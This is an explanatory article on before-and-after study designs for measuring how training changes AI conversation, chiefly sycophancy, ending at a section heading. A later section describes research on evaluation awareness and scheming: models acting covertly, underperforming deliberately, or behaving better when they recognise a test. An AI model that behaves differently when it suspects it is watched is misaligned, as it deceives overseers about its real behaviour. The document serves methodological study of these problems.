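# Baseline, Intervention and Follow-up Studies of How Training Changes an AI System's Conversation

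## What a baseline, intervention and follow-up study is

In a baseline, intervention and follow-up study of an AI system, researchers measure some feature of how the system converses, train the system, measure the feature again, and then measure it once more later. Researchers in education, psychology and medicine have studied people this way for decades. With an AI system, the aim is to learn whether that training changed how the system converses and whether the change lasts.

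A chatbot may replace a correct answer with a wrong one when the user objects. Researchers count this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users and agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested for it in OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish a copy from each major stage of its training. They asked each copy 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical questions, then challenged its answers with four escalating kinds of rebuttal, from a simple objection to one with a citation. The earliest copy, which had trained only on general text, abandoned correct answers at a rate of 78.4%. The rate fell to 60.5% after a round of training on example responses, then rose to 67.9% in the finished version, which had been trained further.

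The 78.4% is the baseline, the round of training on example responses is the intervention, the 60.5% is the posttest and the 67.9% is the follow-up. This intervention was general training in how to respond to instructions and was not designed to make OLMo 3 stand its ground. Other interventions target the behaviour directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the training data pair a plain question with the same question from a user who says they like a wrong answer. Some training also changes conversation in ways its designers did not want. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic. Most measurements of sycophancy come from finished, released models, as *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) points out, and a single measurement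 of a finished model has no baseline to compare it with.

### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A very large set of numbers, the weights, determines those probabilities. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

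Training means adjusting a model's weights. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but has had no practice in answering people. In the study by Yang and colleagues, base models often responded to a question by making up questions of their own. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning, the intervention in the OLMo 3 case, uses prompts paired with good responses and makes such responses more probable. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better.

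In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. Between its posttest and follow-up, OLMo 3 first went through preference training, after which its rate of abandoned answers was 63.8%. It then went through reinforcement learning with rewards based on results a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

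A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Anyone who has it can test it again or train it further. Ordinary conversation does not change the weights. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier message only because the software feeds the transcript in again with every turn.

Software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A reply produced this way is called a sampled response. The same checkpoint can keep its answer in one sample and drop it in the next, so a single conversation provides little evidence. Studies therefore report a rate over many items, where an item is one test prompt or scripted conversation. The responses also have to be scored. In the OLMo 3 case, the judge was a language model that marked answers as correct or incorrect.

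*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) avoided both the draw and the judge by using multiple-choice questions and reading the probability of each answer letter directly. As a check, the study also let the model write its answer, always taking the most probable token. The written letter matched the reading in at least 98.5% of cases, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. The reading covers only one token, and a model that reasons at length before answering may behave differently.

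### Notation and origin

The standard notation comes from research on teaching. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, wrote O for an observation, X for the treatment under study and R for random assignment to groups, with time running from left to right. A study of one group with a baseline and a posttest is then

O1 X O2

and a follow-up adds a third observation:

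O1 X O2 O3

For OLMo 3, O1 is 78.4%, X is supervised fine-tuning, O2 is 60.5% and O3 is 67.9%. The notation has nothing between O2 and O3 because people can change with time alone. A stored checkpoint does not, so a study of a model has to include what happened between the two measurements, which here was two more stages of training.

Campbell and Stanley drew on W. A. McCall's *How to Experiment in Education* (1923) and examined 16 designs. They considered O1 X O2 better than measuring a group only once, after the treatment, but presented it as a "bad example" because so many things besides X could explain a difference between the two observations. They found the design acceptable in many physical laboratories, where scientists can isolate the object of study well enough to rule out other explanations. How far to trust such a study of a language model therefore depends a good deal on whether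 the model is more like a classroom or an isolated object in a laboratory.

They also recommended later posttests, at intervals such as one month, six months and a year, because of findings on persuasion by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his associates. A discredited speaker had no effect on listeners at first, but could have a significant one a month later unless someone reminded the listeners who had spoken. An immediate posttest would have missed this effect. Even a long series of observations does not settle the cause, however. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Some Research Designs*, a teaching summary, notes that such a series shows a trend but has no control for outside events.

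Clinical and behavioural researchers use a related sequence on single patients. They record a behaviour over a baseline period, introduce a treatment, and often withdraw it. If the behaviour returns to its old level each time the treatment stops, the treatment probably caused the change. Researchers cannot switch off fine-tuning in this way, but they can go back to the earlier checkpoint.

### Change, cause and persistence

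A study of the form O1 X O2 O3 bears on three easily confused questions: whether the behaviour changed, whether the training caused the change, and whether the change lasts.

Whether training appears to change a behavior can depend on the test. Tülu 3 started from the public base model Llama 3.1. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's rate of abandoned answers from 59.0% to 50.9% when it faced a string of rebuttals with reasons and citations. Yao and colleagues tested the same base model and the same stage of Tülu 3 with multiple-choice questions and a single unexplained objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." On that test, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than the base model, however firmly the model had held them. The two findings need not conflict, because the tests applied different kinds of pressure and the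 two groups scored the replies differently. But neither result can be treated as a general measure of Tülu 3's sycophancy.

The question of cause needs a definition. The causal effect of the training is the difference between the score of the trained model and the score that the same model would have had at the same moment without the training. Write Y₁(t) for the score at time t with the training and Y₀(t) for the score at time t without it. With the posttest at time t₂, the effect is

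Y₁(t₂) − Y₀(t₂).

The study observes Y₁(t₂) at the posttest, but its baseline is Y₀(t₁), from an earlier moment. Chance variation aside, the observed difference therefore has two parts:

O2 − O1 = [Y₁(t₂) − Y₀(t₂)] + [Y₀(t₂) − Y₀(t₁)].

The difference between the baseline and follow-up scores combines the effect of the training with whatever would have changed anyway. Suppose a rate falls from 78% to 60% after training, while an untrained copy, scored again alongside the trained one, gets 73% because the judge has become more lenient. Of the 18-point drop, 13 points are the effect of the training and 5 come from the change in the judge.

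"Without the training" is also ambiguous. It can mean with no training at all, or with everything except the one ingredient of interest (a control arm). The OLMo 3 checkpoints before and after supervised fine-tuning differ by that whole stage, so any real difference between them came from the stage as a whole, and comparing them can't show which of its data produced it. An experiment in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) shows how easy it is to credit the wrong ingredient. Adding a sycophancy-related feature to a model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut the sycophancy it learned by 53.5 points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At stronger doses, however, adding random directions cut it as much or more in the same model, so the chosen feature was not the only addition that could disturb the training in this way.

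To test whether an effect persists, researchers need to compare the trained model at follow-up with a copy that skipped the intervention but went through the same later training. Comparing O3 with O2 is not enough. If the later training makes any model more sycophantic, O3 will be higher than O2 even when the trained model is still as far below the copy as it was at the posttest. Among the three models that Yang and colleagues followed, OLMo 3 went back up between O2 and O3, while Tülu 3 fell further, from 50.9% to 45.7%, and SmolLM3, a smaller model, fell from 53.4% to 42.6%. With only one row of observations for OLMo 3, we cannot tell whether the fine-tuning wore off or the later stages added sycophancy.

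### The classical threats

Campbell and Stanley listed eight kinds of outside influence that can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. The eighth combines others on the list, and the other seven all have some counterpart in the study of language models.

| Threat | With people | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| History | Some other event happens between the measurements | The provider updates the model, or the developer runs other training in the same interval |
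| Maturation | Pupils grow older or more tired; patients heal | None in a frozen checkpoint; a model still in training may change with any extra training, whatever its content |
| Testing | Taking a test once alters the second score | Test items or close copies of them get into the training data |
| Instrumentation | Scorers tire, or their standards shift | The judge, its instructions or the sampling settings change |
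| Regression | People picked for extreme scores come out nearer the average next time | Items or models picked for a bad baseline look better on a second test |
| Attrition | Participants drop out | Unreadable responses drop out, and more of them at one measurement than at another |
| Selection | The groups differed before the treatment | The trained model and the comparison model began as different checkpoints |

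Campbell and Stanley use the term "history" for outside events that occur between measurements and could affect the result. In one of their examples, Collier had students read Nazi propaganda in 1940 and measured their attitudes, but France fell while they were reading. The closest equivalent for a language model is an unannounced update to a model that researchers access over the internet. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that providers make such updates and asks researchers to record collection dates and model specifications.

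Taking a test affects people and models differently. Campbell and Stanley reported that inexperienced test-takers gain as much as three to five IQ points when they take a test a second time, with no teaching in between. A model's weights don't change when it takes a test, so it gains nothing from having taken one, but it can gain a great deal from training on the test questions. This is why *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* drew its training questions from three datasets and its test questions from a fourth.

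Attrition can affect studies of AI systems as well as studies of people, and it affected both of the studies that followed sycophancy from the base model onwards. Yang and colleagues filtered out incoherent output, which was especially common in base models. The 78.4% for the OLMo 3 base model therefore describes only the output that was coherent enough to score, while the 60.5% describes a model that could hold a conversation. Yao and colleagues excluded the base model of OLMo 2, an earlier member of the same family, from their conversational test because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. A base model is therefore an awkward baseline for any study of conversation, and starting from a checkpoint that can already converse avoids most of these problems.

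All seven threats concern internal validity, Campbell and Stanley's term for whether the treatment made a difference in this particular study. External validity, also their term, is whether the finding carries over to other models, users and topics. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) applies their approach to language models and combines it with an older concern of psychological testing, which is what a score means. He argues that research on language models needs both, because the same output often serves as the measurement and as the result of the experiment, so an unreliable measure also undermines the causal conclusion.

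### How a model differs from a patient or a pupil

Researchers in medicine and education have to infer what would have happened without the treatment, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. A checkpoint can be copied exactly, so a researcher can train one copy, leave the other alone and test both. Testing the unchanged copy measures Y₀(t₂), the follow-up result without the training, which researchers can never observe in a before-and-after study of people.

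A researcher can also store the untrained copy for a year without its weights changing, then run it beside the trained model on the same day, with the same items and the same judge. Campbell and Stanley advised teachers to shuffle the early and late essays together and grade them without knowing which came first. With stored checkpoints, a researcher can also generate both sets of responses afresh.

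Hovland's group tested different people at each delay because an earlier posttest can affect a later one. A frozen model doesn't need this precaution, because a new conversation starts without any trace of the last one, provided the software adds no stored notes about the user. Researchers can give the same checkpoint the same test a hundred times, and the spread of its scores shows how much of a difference sampling alone could produce.

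Finally, training can continue from one checkpoint along two branches. For example, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 base model into a chatbot, Llama 3.1 Instruct, and Tülu 3 was trained from the same base model with a different recipe. Yao and colleagues asked both models the same questions, then had a simulated user reply with a wrong answer. On the questions where the models had been firmest, Llama 3.1 Instruct switched to the wrong answer nearly every time, while Tülu 3 switched between a third and three quarters of the time, depending on the stage of training. The shared base model cannot explain this gap. But the recipes differed in many ways, and the researchers say their study cannot identify which difference was responsible. Identifying it would require branches that differ in only one respect.

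These advantages bring a study of a downloadable model, run on the researcher's own machines, fairly close to the isolated laboratory conditions in which Campbell and Stanley would accept O1 X O2. They mostly disappear when the model is available only through a company's service, because an outsider can't freeze it or see what changed. Even in the best case, testing a thousand copies of a trained checkpoint shows only how that one model behaves, not whether a second run of the same training would have produced another like it.

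## When a changed score is a changed way of conversing

To measure a baseline for sycophancy, researchers must define the behaviour, write test items, choose a script and sampling settings, score the replies and divide one count by another. The resulting percentage depends on all of these choices, and it can change after training for reasons that have little to do with how the model treats its users.

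### From a behaviour to a rate

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. A study using this definition has to find out what the model would have answered without the user's opinion.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition and reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases across three commercial chatbots. That figure includes "progressive" sycophancy, in which a model under pressure replaces a wrong answer with a right one. According to *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark paper that reviewed this work, most of the changes were progressive. Training a model to accept good corrections could therefore raise its sycophancy score.

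Other tests have no answer key. ELEPHANT, for example, measures how far a chatbot protects the user's self-image. Syco-bench has separate tests for taking sides, mirroring the user and accepting delusions, among others. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between them, so a lower score on one test of sycophancy is weak evidence of a lower score on another.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) contains 600 multiple-choice items based on 272 underlying questions, and covers eight subject areas and three levels of difficulty. The simulated user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests a specific wrong answer, and the prompts come in three fixed wordings so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. Shapira and colleagues had a separate model pick the most plausible wrong option for each question, since a random one would probably be easier to resist.

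In a single-turn script, the user's opinion comes with the question, while in a multi-turn script the model answers first and the user then objects, perhaps several times. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, introduced SYCON Bench, a set of free-form multi-turn conversations of this kind. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports that models gave way on it at average rates of 33.8% in debates about opinions, 65.9% on questions with a false premise and 76.4% on questions about social stereotypes. The debate average covers 10 models and the others 17, so the comparison is rough, but the type of script clearly makes a large difference. Small changes of wording can also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question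 instead of making an assertion.

Researchers can sample several replies to each item or always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), as long as the baseline and posttest use the same settings.

Scoring is easy when the reply is a letter. For free text, most studies use another language model as the judge, and its errors distort the size of any change. *PersistBench* (2026) reports a check of a sycophancy judge against 50 replies that people had labelled. The judge was right on 78% of them. Its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged 25 of the 31 sycophantic replies and also 5 of the 19 acceptable ones. If the true share of sycophantic replies is p, such a judge will on average report

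(25/31)p + (5/19)(1 − p) ≈ 0.26 + 0.54p.

A real fall of 20 percentage points would show up as a fall of about 11, assuming the judge makes the same kinds of error at both measurements. That assumption may fail if training changes the model's tone or if someone changes the judge.

Studies also differ in the unit they score. SYCON Bench records whether the model has given way at each turn. The judge in *FIGS* (2026) reads the whole conversation and scores it on two separate scales, so that a warm reply does not count as sycophantic just for being warm. A conversation fails on a scale if it scores 2 or more, so a model's scores can fall from 3 to 2 without changing its failure rate.

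### Conditional rates and their denominators

A model cannot abandon a correct answer that it never gave. Many studies therefore count only the questions that the model answered correctly before the user objected. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, define the rate of unsupported yielding as

yielding = (correct at first, wrong after pressure) ÷ (correct at first)

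and the rate of rational updating as

updating = (wrong at first, correct after evidence) ÷ (wrong at first).

Both are conditional rates. The condition is sensible, but training can change which questions meet it.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at baseline. It knows 40 of them well and gives way on 4 of those. Its knowledge of the other 20 is shaky, and it gives way on 16. Its yielding rate is 20/60, or 33%. If training then damages its knowledge so that it gets all 20 shaky questions wrong from the start, but it behaves exactly as before on the rest, its yielding rate falls to 4/40, or 10%. The model would look much firmer, when it had only come to know less.

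In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) asked Llama 3.1 70B a thousand trivia questions, replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. Before training, the model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% when challenged. After training only on examples of resisting bad arguments, it fell by just 0.4 points, from 43.9% to 43.5%. The model no longer flip-flopped, but it was also much less accurate before it was challenged. The 43.9% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 27.8 points, and in some of the runs the model had learned to refuse to answer.

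A difference in accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. If a model is correct at first on a share A of the questions, gives way on a share y of those, and corrects itself on a share u of the rest after the same challenge, its final accuracy is

A(1 − y) + (1 − A)u.

A model that abandons 50 right answers and corrects 50 wrong ones shows no net change in accuracy. Reporting A, y and u at each measurement avoids this problem and also shows whether the denominator changed. It changed when Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure. The model's accuracy before any pushback rose by 7.8 points on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and fell by 7.1 points on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking set.

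Another remedy is to compare yielding only on questions that the model answered correctly at both baseline and posttest. In the invented example, that gives 4/40 both times, so the false improvement disappears. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they measure quality of life among surviving patients, but they can't tell which survivors would also have lived without the treatment. With greedy decoding, a researcher can check whether each checkpoint answered each question correctly. The result applies only to questions the model answered correctly both times, so it can supplement the full rates but can't replace them.

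### Replies that nobody can score

Some replies break off, turn into gibberish or never state an answer. Leaving them out means assuming that the model would have given in on them as often as on the rest. That is a strong assumption when a base model produces far more such replies than a trained one, as in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

A simple check is to calculate the most extreme results that the missing replies allow. Suppose users push back on 500 correct answers at each measurement. At baseline, 100 of the model's replies are unreadable, and it gives way in 240 of the other 400, or 60%. At posttest, only 10 are unreadable, and it gives way in 245 of the other 490, or 50%. If the model gave way in none of the unreadable baseline replies, the baseline rate would be 240/500, or 48%. If it gave way in all of them, the rate would be 340/500, or 68%. The same calculation gives a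 posttest rate between 49% and 51%. The apparent 10-point fall could therefore be anything from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise.

These limits are wide because they rest on no assumptions. Researchers can narrow them by sampling the unreadable items again or by having people read those items. They should also separate refusals from garbled text, because a refusal is part of how the model converses, and a user would notice if a chatbot began to decline every question it might get wrong.

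A scoring rule may also count empty replies as yielding without anyone having decided that it should. Read literally, the formula that Ma and colleagues use does this, because it counts any second answer other than the correct one as yielding. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) altered a model's internal activity, and it sometimes produced no text. They dropped these empty replies and marked the affected settings on their plots, so a reader can see where the averages lack data. A before-and-after study can show missing data too by reporting, at each measurement, how often the model kept its answer, gave way or gave no usable answer.

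### Pushback that deserves a change of mind

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test in which the user is always wrong. To distinguish better judgement from stubbornness, a test also needs items in which the user is right. A test of any ability can mislead if it has only one kind of item. For example, the dispute over whether GPT-4 had become worse at identifying prime numbers arose largely because every number in the original test was prime.

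Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built a test in which half the items are attempts to talk the model out of a correct answer and half offer it a correct answer in place of a wrong one. They trained three models in different ways, using dialogues in which two smaller models argued over trivia questions. One version was trained only on examples of resisting bad arguments, and another on a balance of resisting and accepting. The table gives the percentage of each kind of item that the models got right.

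| Model | Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Resisting only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resisting only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
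| Llama 3.1 70B | Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training to resist made the two smaller models better at resisting but ruined their acceptance of valid corrections. The 70B model became worse at both resisting and accepting valid corrections. But on a separate misinformation test, where the other party was always wrong, the same training cut the 70B model's rate of adopting false claims from 60.8% to 15.1%, while balanced training cut it only to 22.7%. Someone relying on that test alone would have wrongly chosen the model trained to resist.

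Ma and colleagues found a similar drawback in four other models. Their simulated user either suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, or supplied a reference note that supported the right one. In a variant, the user presented the note's content as their own opinion. Before training, the average yielding rate ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3 8B to 73.6% for Llama 3.2 3B, and the average rate of updating on a reference note ranged from 53.7% to 64.1%. Ma and colleagues then trained the models on preference pairs that favoured keeping a correct answer under pressure, and tested each model on four sets of questions.

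In three of the models, this training reduced yielding on all four sets. In nine of those 12 pairings of model and set, updating got worse for at least one way of presenting the evidence. The largest drop in updating was on EX-FEVER, where Llama 3.1 8B's yielding fell by 32.9 points, but its updating fell by 53.7 points when the evidence came as reference notes and by 48.9 points when it came in the user's own voice. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, true and false, which may make it especially easy to learn never to switch.

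However, the count of nine includes trivial losses as well as large ones. One of the nine is Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions, where updating rose by 0.1 points with one presentation and fell by 3.0 with the other. The test portion of that set has 120 questions, and the model gets somewhat more than half of them wrong at first, so three points is about two questions. On PopQA, the same model improved on both measures, with yielding down 41.9 points and updating up about 10, so the loss is common but not inevitable. Qwen3 8B, which seldom yielded to begin with, yielded more often on all four sets after training to resist.

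Shapira and colleagues found the same link across different released models. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 would seem far less sycophantic. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from a source described as reliable less often, at 27% against 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct and replaced a wrong answer. Instructions against sycophancy made both models less likely to adopt suggestions from either the user or the source, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

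It is harder to say what a model should do with a correct suggestion that comes without evidence. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right, since the model has no access to the answer key. Sinha instead measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones, and reports that a model willing to change its answer is not necessarily selective. Models arguably have some ability to tell which suggestions are correct. In the balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and the alternative. A suggestion without evidence can thus help by introducing an answer that the model rates as plausible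 but had not produced.

In the items of Ma and colleagues, evidence always supports the right answer and unsupported pressure always favours a wrong one, so a model could get a perfect score by accepting every reference note and ignoring every bare opinion. Ruling this out takes items in which the user is right with evidence, right without it, wrong with evidence and wrong without it. Shapira and colleagues cover the case of a wrong answer with evidence by attributing wrong answers to apparently credible sources, and models followed these far more often than they followed the user's own belief.

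### Training close to the test

Campbell and Stanley's threat of testing takes two forms in language models. In one, the intervention trains the model on the test or on something very like it. The problem is material added between the baseline and the posttest, because copies of test items already in the pretraining data affect both alike and don't by themselves produce a difference between them.

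Exact copies of test questions are fairly easy to find and remove from the training data, but questions that resemble them are harder to deal with. Ma and colleagues kept their training and test questions separate but drew both from the same four sets, so their results cover new questions of a familiar type. If the training also uses the same pushback phrase as the test, a model may learn to respond to that phrase but remain just as easy to sway with different wording.

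Researchers can check how far a training effect extends by testing on questions that differ from the training data to varying degrees. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models on dialogues about trivia questions, then measured how often an adversary could talk them into false claims on other question sets. For Llama 3.1 70B, the balanced training cut that rate from 76.0% to 9.6% on one version of Natural Questions, which consists of factual queries much like trivia. The rate fell from 72.0% to 37.5% on yes-or-no questions, and only from 38.5% to 27.5% on TruthfulQA. This pattern is consistent with the effect weakening as questions become less like the training data, though the sets differ in other ways too.

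*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations shifted a model's political opinions, but the shift shrank as the questions moved away from the subject of the training, though it still influenced a separate task on gender bias. Models fine-tuned on documents about topics such as factory farming changed their sentiment on directly related questions but not on tangential ones. So a posttest close to the training material can be accurate about that material and still overstate how much the model's conversation has changed.

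### Models that recognise a test

In the threat's other form, a model picks up signs that it is being tested and responds differently because of them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term need not imply anything like human awareness. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental dependence on features of a test, which is a failure of robustness, from strategic dependence, in which the model pursues different objectives in different settings. In both cases, the test score is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

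*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* is a before-and-after study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. A central problem in the study was whether a changed score reflected a change in how the models behaved. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The researchers used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to consult written principles against covert action in their reasoning before acting. The tests went well beyond the training material, with 26 evaluations in more than 180 simulated environments. The average rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

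These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the researchers searched that text for signs that the model thought its alignment was being tested. Such signs were common and became more common after the training. The researchers also altered the written reasoning to vary this awareness. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more frequent when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the fall in covert actions after training.

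A model's measured rate of covert action can fall even if its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 20% when it does not. If it recognises 10% of the tests at baseline, its measured rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%. If training raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 5.6%. In ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate is 20% before and after training.

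The same arithmetic limits how much recognition can explain. Suppose recognition were the only thing that changed in o3, and that recognising a test never makes covert action more likely. The rate of covert action in unrecognised situations must then be at least 13%, because 13% is the average over recognised and unrecognised ones. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4%, the model would have to recognise the test in at least 97% of the cases where it would otherwise have acted covertly (1 − 0.4/13). This high threshold makes it more likely that the training also had some effect of its own, but doesn't prove it, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

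Work from 2026 suggests that such silence is common. Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness at each training stage of OLMo 3, using three replies to each of a thousand prompts from an honesty test. A judge found some sign of awareness in 0.5% of replies from the smaller base model and 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning. In the larger model, the figure rose from 0.9% to 3.4%, then to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Nearly all of this increase was in the category "weak or ambiguous". Explicit statements about being tested were rarer in the trained checkpoints than in the base models, and stayed well below 1% throughout.

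The researchers also tested whether the models' internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models, a simple linear measure could tell them apart better than chance in at least one layer. But it hardly predicted which replies would mention a test, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. If a model's written comments are such a poor guide to what the model has detected, deleting the replies that mention a test won't remove the problem from a study.

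*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses two kinds of measurement. The unprompted kind counts how often the model mentions a test without being asked. In the prompted kind, researchers show the model a finished conversation and ask whether it came from a test, or show it two and ask which one did. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports the institute's finding that, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, prompted detection rose from 12.5% to 45.5% while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Spontaneous mentions alone would suggest that evaluation awareness had fallen. Prompted detection is also inconclusive, because a model may recognise a test when asked without having recognised it while answering.

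Researchers learn more by varying a model's beliefs than by observing them. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment on how models' own values bias their answers, in which every prompt began with a note saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note made almost all the models mention evaluation more often and greatly reduced the bias. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had not already silently recognised the test, because if they had, the note would have made no difference.

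Researchers can use the same device in a before-and-after study by testing the old and new checkpoints both with and without the note. If the new checkpoint improves on the old one without the note, but the two behave alike with it, growing recognition is a likely explanation. If the improvement is the same in both conditions, recognition probably isn't the main cause. This comparison is weakened if the note also works as an instruction to be careful, which it may.

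The kind of test a model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes cases where Qwen3 32B reasons that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it reasons that the user is testing its limits. On a set of safety prompts, the model complied 24 to 46 points more often when it suspected a test of ability. In a sycophancy test, a model might likewise keep its answer if it suspects a test of knowledge but give in if it suspects a test of politeness. The overall rate at which a model suspects a test is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the error.

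Researchers can attribute a change in evaluation awareness to training only if they compare checkpoints that differ in little else. Bharadwaj's Alignment Forum post points to OLMo 3 32B Think and its successor OLMo 3.1, which share a base model and use the same data at every later stage. The post also describes work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK institute, in which newer open models mentioned evaluation more often and appeared safer as a result. If that holds generally, a series of before-and-after studies would show safety steadily improving even if behaviour outside the tests did not change.

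### The Solomon four-group design

Taking a test before a treatment may change how well the treatment works. A questionnaire about prejudice, for instance, might make people pay closer attention to a film about prejudice, so that the film works better on them than on people who haven't answered the questionnaire. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design to detect this effect, which randomly divides people into four groups, only two of which take the pretest.

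| Group | Pretest | Treatment | Posttest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O1 | X | O2 |
| 2 | O3 | none | O4 |
| 3 | none | X | O5 |
| 4 | none | none | O6 |

The effect of the treatment on people who took the pretest is O2 − O4, and on people who did not it is O5 − O6. The difference between the two,

(O2 − O4) − (O5 − O6),

shows how far the effect depends on the pretest. If the film changes attitudes by 12 points in the pretested groups and by 4 in the others, 8 of the 12 points would be absent in an audience that had filled in no questionnaire.

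A pretest doesn't change a model's weights, so the original version of this design wastes computing time when the model is a downloaded checkpoint. Groups 1 and 3 would train the same model in the same way, and any difference between them would come from chance.

The pretest can still influence the training through the researchers. Ma and colleagues built their preference pairs from the answers each model gave before training, so part of the baseline measurement became part of the treatment. They measured the effect on other questions to avoid testing the models on questions used in their training. The test also shapes the result, though less visibly, when a team tries ten versions of its training and keeps the one with the best posttest score, even if no test item entered the training data. With a commercial chatbot, the provider may also use the test conversations in later training, or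 the product may store notes about the user who ran the test.

Researchers can apply Solomon's logic by dividing the items instead of the models. They randomly split the items into two halves, use one half and the baseline replies to it to inform the training, and keep the other half from the training and from anyone who makes decisions about it. One copy of the checkpoint then gets the real training. Another gets sham training of the same form and amount, with neutral examples built from the same items in place of the active content. Testing both copies on both halves gives four scores, and the same subtraction applies. If the real training lowers yielding by 30 points more than the sham on the exposed items but by only 10 points more on the held-out items, then 20 of the 30 points are specific to the exposed items.

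This version does not detect whether a model recognises the test, because a model can recognise fresh items as a test just as easily as exposed ones. It also does not cover carryover within a single conversation, the only place where a pretest can affect a frozen model's later answers. In a multi-turn script, the model's first answer stays in the transcript when the user objects, and that answer may affect the model's reply. Researchers can check this by measuring the first answer in one conversation and introducing the user's opinion in a new one. Shapira and colleagues ran their comparison of sources with and without a prior answer in the transcript, and found the same general pattern both ways.

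## Chance variation and regression to the mean

Suppose researchers give a model the same 500 scripted conversations before and after training, and a judge marks each reply as a pass or a failure. The model fails 120 conversations before training and 85 after, so its failure rate falls 7 points, from 24% to 17%. Even if the conversations are well designed and the judge makes no mistakes, chance could account for some of this fall. Each reply is one random draw from those the model could have given, and the 500 conversations are a sample of the many that researchers could have used.

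How much luck could matter depends on what happened to each item:

| | Passed at posttest | Failed at posttest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at baseline | 345 | 35 | 380 |
| Failed at baseline | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Total | 415 | 85 | 500 |

The trained model passes 70 items that it used to fail, and fails 35 that it used to pass.

### The standard error of a paired difference

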